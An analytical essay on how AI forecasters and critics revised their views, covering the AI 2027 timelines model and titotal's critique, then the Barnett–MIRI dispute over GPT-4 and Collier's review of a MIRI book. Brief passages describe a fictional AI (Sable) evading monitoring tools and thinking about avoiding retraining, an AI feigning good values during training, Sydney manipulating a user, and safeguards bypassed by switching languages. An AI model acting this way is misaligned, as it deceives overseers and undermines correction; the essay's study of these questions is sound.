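Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the program runs many times with values drawn from a range and reports the spread of dates. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for the superhuman coder was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second. His own overall median was later, 2030, because he suspected the model left things out. Kokotajlo's was 2028. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. That was close to the authors' *mode*, the date they thought most likely, and earlier than their medians because they also gave some probability to much later dates.

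### What the critics found

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique almost as long as the supplement, part of it about the infinite horizon. On the superexponential curve, the doublings add up to at most 45 months, so the starting horizon hardly matters. A Reddit user had changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

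The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. It says doublings get easier as systems become more capable, so a system with a tiny horizon should be at an earlier and slower part of the curve. That is a reasonable defence of the curve, although users of the published code had to lengthen the first doubling themselves.

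titotal also attacked the reasons given for the curve. The supplement had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and that this made superexponential growth more likely. titotal pointed out that the effect runs the other way: if older models sat unreleased for longer, progress between models was slower than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to delete the argument.

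Other objections concerned presentation. AI 2027 fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but its simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. A graph on the AI 2027 website showed a horizon curve that the model had not produced, and two of the authors had cited new AI systems landing near that curve as weak evidence for their forecast. The authors accepted that they should have used a real run of the model or labelled the graph more clearly. They added that the model's central run predicted shorter horizons for 2025 than the graph showed, so the graph had understated their case. titotal also withdrew a mistaken claim that the supplement had left out a parameter.

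The broadest objection was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little data behind it. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's measurements, with predicted arrival dates for the superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. The forecasters liked this demonstration but disagreed with the conclusion. Lifland argued that someone deciding whether to go to law school must assume something about when AI will transform work, even if they refuse to put a number on it. He thinks a rough model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Checking the code could not settle this disagreement, and neither side changed its position.

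A second reader, Peter Johnson, sent corrections. The authors had promised to pay for good criticism, and they gave him and titotal $500 each.

### One bug and nine months

titotal found the most consequential mistake by running the model backwards. The formula that raises the research multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 also gives values for the past, and for 2022 it gave about 0.6. Read literally, AI tools made researchers slower in 2022 than they would have been with no AI at all. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made progress 3% to 30% faster.

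Let $x$ be the fraction of the way from the present to the superhuman coder. The published code and the formula that Lifland says he intended were

$$m_{\text{published}}(x)=1.1^{\,1-x}\times 8.5^{\,x},\qquad m_{\text{intended}}(x)=1+0.1^{\,1-x}\times 7.5^{\,x}.$$

The published and intended formulas for how much AI speeds up research both start at 1.1 and end at 8.5. Halfway, the published formula gives 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87, so the published model had AI speeding up research far too early. Extended into the past, the intended formula never falls below 1. According to the AI Futures Project, this fix on its own makes the median forecast of the time-horizon method nine months later.

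All the corrections together moved that median 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The nine-month shift from titotal's criticism comes from changing one thing in the original model. The same fix can move the median more or less once other changes are in place, so titotal's criticism does not necessarily account for a third of the total shift.

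In a simplified version of the model, the original forecast required roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace to reach the superhuman coder. The code averages the research multiplier with a multiplier of 1 for computing power, which AI does not speed up. The calendar time is the 60 months divided by that average, which changes over time. Suppose the other corrections raised the 60 months to a hypothetical 90.

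| Progress needed, at the 2024 pace | Time with the published multiplier | Time with the intended multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 months | 31.4 months | 39.0 months |
| 90 months | 47.1 months | 58.5 months |

Fixing the multiplier first adds 7.6 months, which is close to the authors' figure of nine. Fixing it last adds 11.4. The total is 27.1 months either way, so the fix accounts for 28% of it if made first and 42% if made last. The Shapley value would average the two.

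The bug fix can also add less when it comes last. This would happen if another correction reduced how much AI speeds up research, because the two corrections would overlap. In the extreme case where AI gives no speed-up, fixing the speed-up formula changes nothing.

### How the authors' verdict changed

Lifland first replied within days, in a comment on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal for finding a few mistakes, but said they did not overturn the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, or significantly move the authors' overall median. He later edited the comment to say that changes prompted by the critique might plausibly move the median significantly. In December 2025 the authors published the 27-month figure.

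Readers can trace how the criticism changed the forecast because the original claim, the edit and the final number are all public. In December the forecasters still disagreed with most of the critique and denied that the model had been "bad". They said that a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is still large, and that errors of this size are normal in a young field. As an example, Kokotajlo cited an OpenAI employee's forecast that running transformative AI would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computing power than running GPT-4, which he thought was far too high.

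The other 18 months are harder to attribute because they combine the effects of Johnson's corrections, changes that titotal influenced less directly, a few small fixes the authors came up with on their own, and interactions among the changes. The authors did not publish a separate figure for Johnson's corrections.

Lifland had already revised the model in May, and the new version was on the website by 8 June, before titotal published the critique. In his first reply, he gave the new version's medians as 2029 for the time-horizon method and 2030 for the other method. August 2027 to January 2029 is 17 months, so at least 17 of the 27 months came before the critique. At most 10 came from later corrections, including the fix for the bug titotal found.

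Johnson may therefore have changed the model more than titotal did, although titotal's critique is the one people remember. This is uncertain, because titotal had been writing to the authors privately for some weeks and may also have prompted part of the May revision. Private correspondence like this is a common reason a hoop test based on publication dates can mislead.

### Where the authors moved away from the critic

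titotal thought the authors had put too much weight on superexponential growth. After thinking about it further, they decided that 45% had been too little.

Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because they measure a task's length by how long it takes people. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite point, which exponential growth never does. Their second argument is that very long tasks depend on a small set of general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should then be easier than going from one minute to two, because nearly all tasks that long use the same skills.

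The April supplement already included the first argument but did not fully endorse it, because an AI might fail more often as tasks got longer, which would keep its horizon finite. titotal quoted that doubt against the forecast, and objected that a person with enough time could do almost anything, so an infinite horizon makes no sense. The AI 2027 team replied that this confuses two ideas of length. There may always be tasks too hard for a given AI, but an infinite horizon in their sense only requires it to manage the tasks that people can do.

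The AI 2027 forecasters conceded some points to critics. They agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence for superexponential growth. Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be before checking what his answers implied, and found that the forecast's curve was too steep at short horizons. In the next model, each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, instead of 10%.

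titotal's bug report even helped the curve that titotal disliked. With the multiplier corrected, the superexponential curve fitted METR's past measurements much better, and the exponential curve fitted the earliest ones worse. The authors admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not tested it before publishing. An observer who counted only movement towards the critic would record a later date and a weaker curve, and would be wrong about the curve.

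### Forecasts after the critique

The forecasts kept changing through 2025 and 2026. The table lists the main changes and the reasons the AI Futures Project recorded for them. The April 2026 row comes from the project's later update. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. An *automated coder* is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. It is an easier milestone than AGI or the superhuman coder.

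| Date | Forecaster and milestone | Change in median | Reason recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Lifland, AGI | 2031 to 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Lifland, AGI | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo, AGI | End of 2029 to 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 story |
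| April 2026 | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Several, including new METR measurements |

The July entry combines a criticism with a reference to "downlift". The project uses "uplift" for how much AI speeds up research, so "downlift" presumably means AI slowing people down. The project's history does not explain the word, but it probably refers to a trial that METR published that month. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Such a result would bear directly on a model that assumes AI already speeds up research.

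METR's trial tested the tools of early 2025, and its method has since become less reliable. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), developers were withholding some tasks from its follow-up study because they expected AI to speed up that work, which will make the study understate how much AI helps. Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on any single task is a less useful measure of AI's effect. METR is changing the study's design. If the trial did lengthen Lifland's forecast in July, part of the reason for lengthening it had weakened by the following spring.

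In December 2025 the project replaced the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the old and new versions with every input at its central value, and in that comparison the superhuman coder moves from January 2027 to December 2031. Those dates differ from the medians given earlier because a single run with central inputs is not the same as the median of many runs. The authors divide the five years roughly as follows:

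- about two years because AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives
- about one year from updated inputs, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected
- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff
- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need

Only 0.6 of the five years, or 12%, is plainly a response to how AI had performed. The two years include the effect of the bug titotal found, which accounts for half of one part of them and so for at most a year. Another part comes from diminishing returns. The old model assumed that software improvements never get harder to find. The forecasters say they had not realised this, and they do not credit a critic with pointing it out. Most of the five years therefore came from their own rethinking, perhaps with help they did not itemise. They say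 better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

This exercise is biased. The forecasters had just spent months improving the model, and how the five years are divided depends on the order in which they made the changes, as did the nine months attributed to the bug. But the list is specific, and the cause outsiders would guess first has the smallest share.

The forecasts reversed direction in the spring of 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One reason was a switch to Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of METR's measurements released in January, on which horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The new figures reflect both better AI systems and a better way of measuring them, and only the first is a development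 in AI. In March METR corrected its method again, which cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, so it would delay a forecast by only about a month if horizons double every four months.

Kokotajlo had said in December that he expected to move towards earlier dates within a few months, partly because of private information. Under the rule Carlsmith discusses, he should have moved his median by the expected amount right away, unless he also saw a small chance of a larger move towards later dates. He did say that he might update in either direction.

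The August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the forecasts only slightly earlier and reported somewhat more confidence because both the model and the evidence had improved. Its subtitle refers to uplift and revenue, two trends Kokotajlo had said in December that he wanted to follow because METR's tasks were becoming too expensive to extend. By May METR was calling its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

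### Credit that went to the wrong cause

In its January 2026 history, the AI Futures Project complained about coverage in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror*. Much of it compared the old mode, 2027, with dates the new model produced from central inputs. The website also showed Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters mistook them for Kokotajlo's. So the reported delay reflected a real change of view, but also a switch to a different statistic and a different forecaster.

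The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* makes the same comparison, reporting that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". This comparison can show a delay even when the forecast has not changed. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest later. The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2029, so a reporter who quotes the most likely year first and the median a year later will report a two-year delay.

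Like-for-like figures show a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. The project treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, so the delays are about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland.

The coverage also suggested that disappointing AI progress had pushed the date back. The Irish Examiner quoted Kokotajlo's post saying that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". But the scenario was always faster than the authors' median forecasts, so progress could be slower than the scenario and still match what they had expected overall. Kokotajlo said in the same post that his timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published.

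Careful readers made similar mistakes. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 "based on events since publication". Kokotajlo had announced that move in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, and had said he made it mainly because of an argument. The claim fails a hoop test, because events after publication cannot have caused a change announced before it.

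The mistake is understandable, because anyone who took the title for a forecast and then heard "2028" would naturally look for something that had happened in between. In a reply under the LessWrong copy of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, one of the AI 2027 authors quotes the website's first footnote. According to the footnote, the story showed roughly the authors' mode, and their medians were later. The author concedes, from memory, that the footnote did not give Kokotajlo's own median. The team had learned his median too late to rewrite the story to take place a year later, so they published it as it was.

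### What rerunning the model can settle

Public code lets strangers check how a correction changes the output, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the mistakes. titotal could plot the multiplier for 2022, and the forecasters could then report the effect of fixing it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier rerun with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero, because that part of the model looked suspicious. That check missed much of what titotal later found. Lifland reported that even with no built-in superexponential growth, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 stayed above 10%.

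The claim that the multiplier formula was a bug rests partly on Lifland's word. titotal thought the formula was simply unjustified, while Lifland says he meant to write a different one. The supplement was not precise enough to prove this, but the original code stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted, which would be odd for someone who intended the published formula.

Nobody can know whether the authors would have found the mistake without titotal. They found another one themselves, in the code for the graph on the website, well after the critique. But the people who saw the supplement before publication did not raise titotal's objections. The authors say that almost none of the story's reviewers looked at it, and that they asked the few who did mainly for estimates of the inputs. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for his view that warnings about AI need traditional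 peer review. Mowshowitz answered that public criticism of this kind is peer review, and that it had worked. The criticism came after the story had reached a very large audience, which titotal gives as the reason for looking at the code at all.

The critics also had much less effect on the authors' beliefs than on the model. In April 2025, when the model gave 2027 or 2028 for the superhuman coder, Lifland had already set his overall median at 2030 because he expected the model's errors to make its dates too early more often than too late. When critics found such errors, the model moved towards the date he already held. His median for AGI moved later by two years that July, but he credits both the corrections and "downlift", and the code can't show how much each contributed.

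Kokotajlo says he chose 2027 for the story early in 2024, based on his own median at the time, which came from a rough version of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument. The later models served mostly as a check, and he says the authors would have rewritten the story if the results had made 2027 implausible. If the bug titotal found had been fixed before publication, the median of the time-horizon method would have been May 2028, still earlier than the other method's December 2028. With every correction made, the chance by the end of 2027 would have been about 30%. By Kokotajlo's own test, the story would probably have changed little.

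## Should GPT-4 have changed MIRI's position, and did it?

The AI 2027 forecasters and their critics agreed that the forecast had changed but disagreed about why. In the dispute over GPT-4 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the two sides disagree about whether MIRI had anything to revise. The critics think MIRI's writers once considered it very hard to tell a machine what people value, and that GPT-4 showed it to be easier. The writers reply that the critics misread them. An observer therefore has to find out what MIRI's position was before asking what changed it, and most of the evidence is a handful of old essays and talks that both sides quote.

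### Barnett's argument

The most careful version of the criticism is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, published in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. He was writing about Yudkowsky, Nate Soares (who joined MIRI in 2014 and is now its president), and their colleague Rob Bensinger.

Barnett distinguishes three things a machine might do with human values. It might understand them, meaning it can work out what people would approve of. It might specify them, by supplying an explicit function that rates how good an outcome is, with judgements close to an ordinary person's. Or it might care about them and act on them. A machine that understands human values doesn't automatically specify them, because it could lie or stay silent when asked.

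His argument then goes like this:

1. MIRI's writers thought it hard to get a specification, and separately hard to make a machine care about what was specified.
2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what a user means, even where the literal words would allow something else. It does this openly, so a programmer can ask it whether an outcome is good and use the answer.
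3. Its judgement is about as good as an ordinary person's, at least for outcomes described in text, and later models will be better.
4. An ordinary person's judgement is good enough. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes was about capturing the judgements that "you would make", and Barnett finds no demand there for an ideal morality that people can't reach.
5. So specification is easier than MIRI portrayed it, and its writers should think alignment as a whole somewhat easier than they did.

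Barnett says in the essay that he is *not* claiming MIRI thought AIs would fail to understand human values. He later added a note at the top repeating this, the point he most wants readers to remember. He also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that anyone has completely solved specification. He guesses that MIRI went wrong on timing, because its writers expected machines to master language only just before AGI, too late to use that skill for alignment.

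The last step needs the most support. In Barnett's summary of MIRI's view, which he calls a caricature, 99% of the problem is pointing an AI at any chosen goal and 1% is choosing the right goal. If MIRI had always weighted the two parts like that, even a perfect specification of the right goal would remove only 1% of the difficulty. If the weights in 2016 were closer to half and half, GPT-4 should have mattered a lot. Barnett therefore needs the old texts to show that MIRI once considered specification a substantial part of the problem.

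### What MIRI's writers replied

All three replied in the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a person would approve of. He considers it straightforward to get something into a machine's predictions but hard to get it into the machine's preferences. On his account, the complexity of human values matters because a complicated goal is harder to install than a simple one. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be part of the machine but are not what stops people from building it.

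Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting, and that Yudkowsky was probably responding to a composite of earlier critics. Barnett was largely right, because Yudkowsky's comment is mostly about what a superintelligence would understand, while Barnett had asked what a much weaker system could give people beforehand. But the ball-bearing comparison does answer the last step of Barnett's argument, because its point is that a specification would be worth little.

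Soares pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, which warns that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also recalled a conversation in late 2021 or early 2022 with people from OpenAI, or perhaps Anthropic, who suggested testing whether language models have trouble with ethical questions. He had predicted that such questions would be no harder for the models than any others, so he saw little reason to change his mind when GPT-4 answered them well.

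Bensinger made the clearest concession. He and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general, and he called this an update to some of their models of AI. But he denied that they had ever thought poor language skills were a large part of why alignment is hard. After Barnett explained the difference between specifying something and merely understanding it, Bensinger said he now saw the difference better, but he still didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a specification an important part of the problem.

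A further reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, described the arrival of AI through deep learning as "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can see how such systems work. It described the central place of language models in AI as "a small update in favor", because people might manage to make readable sentences an essential part of how the machine thinks. He gave hardly any credit to the models' good answers about values.

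MIRI's writers reported that they had revised their expectations about language and that deep learning had made at least one of them more pessimistic. But they deny that they should have made the revision Barnett asked for.

A commenter, Martin Randall, offered Soares a way to reconcile his account with Barnett's. Barnett was comparing MIRI's views in roughly 2007 with the evidence of 2023, but GPT-3 came out in 2020. If Soares updated on GPT-3, he had already done so when he made his prediction, and GPT-4 could not surprise him further. By the same reasoning, Soares's recollection of a prediction from late 2021, more than a year after GPT-3, is no evidence of what he would have predicted in 2016.

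### What the old texts support

Neither side's memory is good evidence here, and Barnett's case rests partly on his memory of MIRI "making a big deal" about specification. The texts are better evidence, but most of them contain passages that support each side.

| Text | Support for Barnett | Support for MIRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) | A wish to get your mother out of a burning building goes wrong unless it covers everything else you care about | The essay can be about how much has to go into a machine's goal, which it could know and still not pursue |
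| Soares's paper on value learning (2016) | He writes that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task" | The abstract separates understanding intentions from acting on them |
| MIRI's technical agenda (2017) | Its authors call it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions for a machine | They say that working out the intended goals is not enough, and that machines could learn values from data |
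| Soares's talk (2017) | Mickey Mouse's magic broom floods the room because its objective leaves out other things he cares about | Soares says the critical work also includes connecting the optimiser correctly to the objective |

The strongest passage for Barnett's case comes from Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Barnett assumes that Yudkowsky wrote the passage. The author wishes for a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value", and says that having one "probably solves the whole problem". The author adds that by 2017 nobody had offered a formal proposal that survived criticism. This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's statement that MIRI never considered such a function important.

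One way out is that "true" value may mean something well beyond ordinary judgement. Yudkowsky had proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, and GPT-4 plainly doesn't supply that. Barnett replies that survival doesn't require such a high standard, and quotes Yudkowsky saying that by alignment he doesn't mean an exact match to human values. That is a fair reply about what people need, but it doesn't establish what "true" meant in the 2017 passage.

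The weakest evidence on Barnett's side is an exchange from 2010. Someone had remarked that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky answered "Well said". Barnett offered this as some support for the view that Yudkowsky expected AI to grasp human concepts only very late. Another reader pointed out that the person who made the remark was comparing AI to chess programs, which went from playing legal moves to beating grandmasters in a few decades. The remark was about the speed of progress, not about which part of alignment is hard.

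Bensinger's best evidence is MIRI's first technical agenda, from 2014, which predates capable language models. He pointed out that it already made clear that the problem was not AI's poor grasp of language. This rules out the crude version of the criticism, in which MIRI thought a superintelligence would misunderstand people. Others had made that version, but Barnett never had.

MIRI's choice of research is also evidence of its views, because people spend years on what they believe matters. According to Bensinger, MIRI worked on making AI systems that people could analyse and understand, and did little on language or machine ethics. That suggests its writers put more weight on controlling a machine's goals than on listing human values. But in his 2017 talk, Soares named both designing a process for learning values and connecting it to the optimiser as the critical work, and did not describe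 either part as 1% of it.

Writers can also change how readers interpret an old text. A reviewer revisiting the dispute about a year later noted that Yudkowsky had added a disclaimer to his essay on wishes, and found it implausible that the essay was not a parable about AI. Bensinger said that, in retrospect, MIRI should have been more explicit about *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a machine to pursue the objective its training is meant to instil. If the old essays were unclear on this, readers could reasonably have concluded that specification was the hard part. The researcher John Wentworth, who sides with MIRI on what it meant, admits that none of its writers explained the central idea well and that most of their arguments were imperfect analogies for it.

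On balance, the texts support Barnett's claim that MIRI presented specification as a serious unsolved difficulty, but not the stronger claim that it was the main one. They also don't show clearly enough how much weight MIRI gave specification to say how much MIRI should have changed its position.

### How large an update was due?

Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to Barnett, argued that GPT-4's good moral answers must be at least some evidence that alignment is easier, because people would have become more worried if GPT-4 had lacked common sense. The size of the update depends on how strongly someone expected good answers even if alignment is too hard. The table varies that expectation for a person who thinks there is a 10% chance that people can manage alignment and a 99% chance that, if they can, a model like GPT-4 will answer moral questions well.

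| Chance of good answers if alignment is too hard | Confidence that people can manage it, after good answers | After poor answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The bottom row matches Soares's account. He expected good answers whether or not alignment is hard, so getting them gave him no reason to change his position. This is consistent, but it implies that anyone with that view also should not have updated if GPT-4 had been hopeless at ethics. Barnett's reading of the old texts puts MIRI in the top row. The two sides could agree on every fact about GPT-4 and still disagree about the update, because their dispute is over what number belongs in the first column for 2016.

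Whether the update should go beyond that depends on how GPT-4's judgement can be used. One commenter suggested that the complexity of values had seemed to make them a tiny target, but that a program can now ask GPT what is good, which takes very few instructions. A defender of MIRI answered that a program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. The next reply was that a person on the phone is slow, lacks context and is less clever than the machine asking, while a language model could be part of the machine itself. That difference is real, but the reply assumes that the rest of the machine will act on the model's judgement.

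Another commenter explained why more knowledge might not help. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits, and each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its chance. If a good goal takes 60 bits and a bad one 40, the bad one is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. For a machine that knows more about the world, the good goal might take only 40 bits and the bad one 20, but the bad one would still be a million times as likely. These numbers are only an illustration. If the gap shrank as models learned from human writing, GPT-4 would be much better news.

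Barnett answers that engineers don't have to leave the goal to chance, because they can use the model's judgements to reward another AI during training. He thinks this, together with a solution to inner alignment, would get people close to an aligned AI of roughly human ability. Kokotajlo pressed him on what such a solution would include. He thought that if it means the AI keeps the intended objective in situations unlike its training, it sounds like nearly the whole problem. Barnett also accepts that a human-level specification might fail in strange ways when a far more capable system optimises for it as hard as it can. He and MIRI therefore agree on more than the tone of the thread suggests, though he regards the specification as good progress and MIRI regards it as progress on the easy part.

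The central disagreement is about training. A commenter on MIRI's side argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, since these make it worse at almost everything, but an AI with bad values can be just as good at astrophysics, so general training improves beliefs without improving values. A critic objected that engineers decide what training punishes, and can make half the examples about behaving well. The defender answered that a machine could learn to behave well because its trainers want that, while keeping a different aim. GPT-4's good behaviour cannot settle this, because a system with the right values and a system that merely acts on them during training would give the same answers. Evidence from deployments would be more direct, but nobody in the thread had a case that both sides had accepted in advance as a test.

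### Collier's wider charge

Two years later, Clara Collier (not the Collier of the process-tracing tests) extended the complaint from one part of MIRI's case to all of it. Her *More Was Possible* (*Asterisk*, September 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence with present methods will cause human extinction. Collier shares their worry about superintelligence but finds their argument bad. She says it gives the impression of being "selectively permeable to evidence", because they include facts that help their case and fall back on pure reasoning when facts don't.

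Her main example is how engineers make AI. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would design an AI by hand, and concluded that it would have alien values. In the book, he and Soares argue that AIs will have alien values because engineers grow them through training and can't design them by hand. If both methods lead to the same conclusion, she suggests, the method was never the reason for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Sydney, the Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, without mentioning that developers have since made such outbursts very rare.

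She also objects that the book assumes a fast takeoff without defending it. The field had largely moved away from this premise before 2019, but MIRI's conclusion stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets only one attempt to align a superintelligence. Collier thinks this holds only if the superintelligence is so unlike earlier systems that nobody can learn from them, and that gradual progress would give people several attempts. Yudkowsky had told her in response to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

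Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agrees that MIRI has long talked about an intelligence explosion, but denies that the book's case needs one. The book's takeover story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until it has already beaten humanity. He compares the single attempt to a mission to deflect an asteroid. Engineers can learn a lot from earlier spacecraft, but if the mission fails, nobody survives to try again. On this view, slow progress gives people more practice on weaker systems but no second attempt at the one that can kill everyone.

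Harms also disputes her history. As he remembers it, the old argument was that nobody knew how to write the right values by hand, or a process that would arrive at them. His account counters the charge that MIRI once blamed sudden shifts in an AI's values, but it also partly supports Barnett, because it makes the difficulty of encoding values central to the old case. "Encode" could mean either producing a specification or installing it in a machine's goals, an ambiguity also found throughout the older texts.

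He then quotes a recent remark by Yudkowsky. The early essays warned of a near miss, in which an AI has almost all human values but lacks one, such as freedom or music, and the future loses most of its worth. Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely on this scenario because present methods are too crude to get that close. He now expects training to get some parts of a machine's goals roughly right in familiar situations, but to produce results far from what people wanted once the machine pushes those goals to extremes. Yudkowsky's conclusion is the same, but a development in AI changed his reasons for it.

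### What Collier conceded

Clara Collier replied under Harms's essay that she should have been more careful with her language. Her earlier drafts had separated an intelligence explosion from fast takeoff and radical discontinuity, but she then chose the most extreme wording, "which I now agree is not accurate". She still holds that the book's story needs a fairly radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. She also objects to the book's certainty. She would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but the book's title says that everyone will die, and she sees gradual progress as a good reason to think that people *might* succeed.

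The review changed too. Harms quotes a passage in which Collier calls the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". The current version says "fast takeoff" instead of "intelligence explosion" and no longer includes the "load-bearing" phrase. Someone who reads the two essays today may think Harms made up the claim he criticizes. It is hard to establish what someone's earlier position was, even when the text is a few weeks old and both writers are acting in good faith.

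The concession didn't end the dispute, and readers went on to check Collier's account against the book. Collier had described its fictional AI, Sable, as waking up with a new desire to escape and developing its own private language of thought. One reader objected that engineers had built that language into Sable from the start, and that the book mentions AI models having thoughts about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. Another reader accepted the correction but thought Collier's point still held, because the story still includes a jump when Sable, during its long run, develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the tools for monitoring it.

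Collier's narrower claim therefore has some merit. The book's scenario doesn't include an intelligence explosion, but the book still has to explain why safeguards that worked on earlier systems will certainly fail on a later one. It gives many examples of safeguards failing, such as models refusing a request in English but granting it in Portuguese. These examples are good evidence that safeguards often fail, but much weaker evidence that every safeguard must fail at the critical moment.

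### Three readings of an unchanged conclusion

MIRI's central conclusion did not change after GPT-4. Its writers may have been unresponsive to criticism, they may hold a theory that GPT-4 doesn't test, or they may have already updated. In all three cases an observer would see no change in 2023, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

*Deafness* has some evidence behind it. Yudkowsky answered an argument that Barnett had disowned in the body of his essay, and Collier points out that the book's replies to objections about whether an AI would kill people could all have appeared in 2008. But Bensinger and Soares asked for clarification and then reported that they understood the critic better, which people who ignore critics don't usually do. Yudkowsky has admitted that he was wrong to doubt neural networks. He has also acknowledged contrary evidence in discussions with his opponents,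 which people who ignore such evidence seldom do. In a transcript from late 2021, he and Ngo discuss whether GPT-3 supports Christiano's view over his own, and Yudkowsky calls it "some evidence" for a closely related view. In another from the same series, he and Christiano argue about the pace of progress, and Yudkowsky volunteers one result that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer" and another that he thinks may refute Christiano.

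Yudkowsky and Soares may have taken criticism into account in the book's treatment of takeoff, even though their conclusion is the same. Critics had attacked the intelligence explosion since at least 2008, and the book's scenario doesn't need one. If their argument had once depended heavily on the explosion, though, their confidence should have dipped when they stopped relying on it. Harms says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky, but not whether they always were. In *Max Harms's Shortform* he agrees with another reviewer, Will MacAskill, that the book's analogy between training and evolution is of limited value, but he still rejects MacAskill's conclusion. An observer who looked only for changed conclusions would miss that agreement.

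*A theory the evidence doesn't touch* is the best supported reading of the main dispute. By 2014 MIRI had already distinguished in writing between an AI understanding what people want and caring about it, so its writers didn't invent the distinction to explain away GPT-4. Bostrom had likewise warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak. But if good behaviour by present systems is weak evidence about future ones, bad behaviour should be weak evidence too, unless there is a reason to treat them differently. One possible reason is that a failure shows that training can go wrong, while a success may only show that the test was easy. MIRI's writers would need to defend that asymmetry case by case, and citing Sydney without mentioning what developers did afterwards doesn't do so.

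*An update already made* fits Randall's suggestion and explains why 2023 brought no visible change. It is less convincing on specification, because MIRI's writers reject it, saying they had nothing to update on that point. In the 2021 transcripts, Yudkowsky treats GPT-3 as some evidence about whether simple methods would scale and how smoothly AI would advance, but neither extract mentions the difficulty of specifying values. The explanation is much more convincing on the timing of language ability, since Bensinger openly reports an update, and much of it could have happened in 2020.

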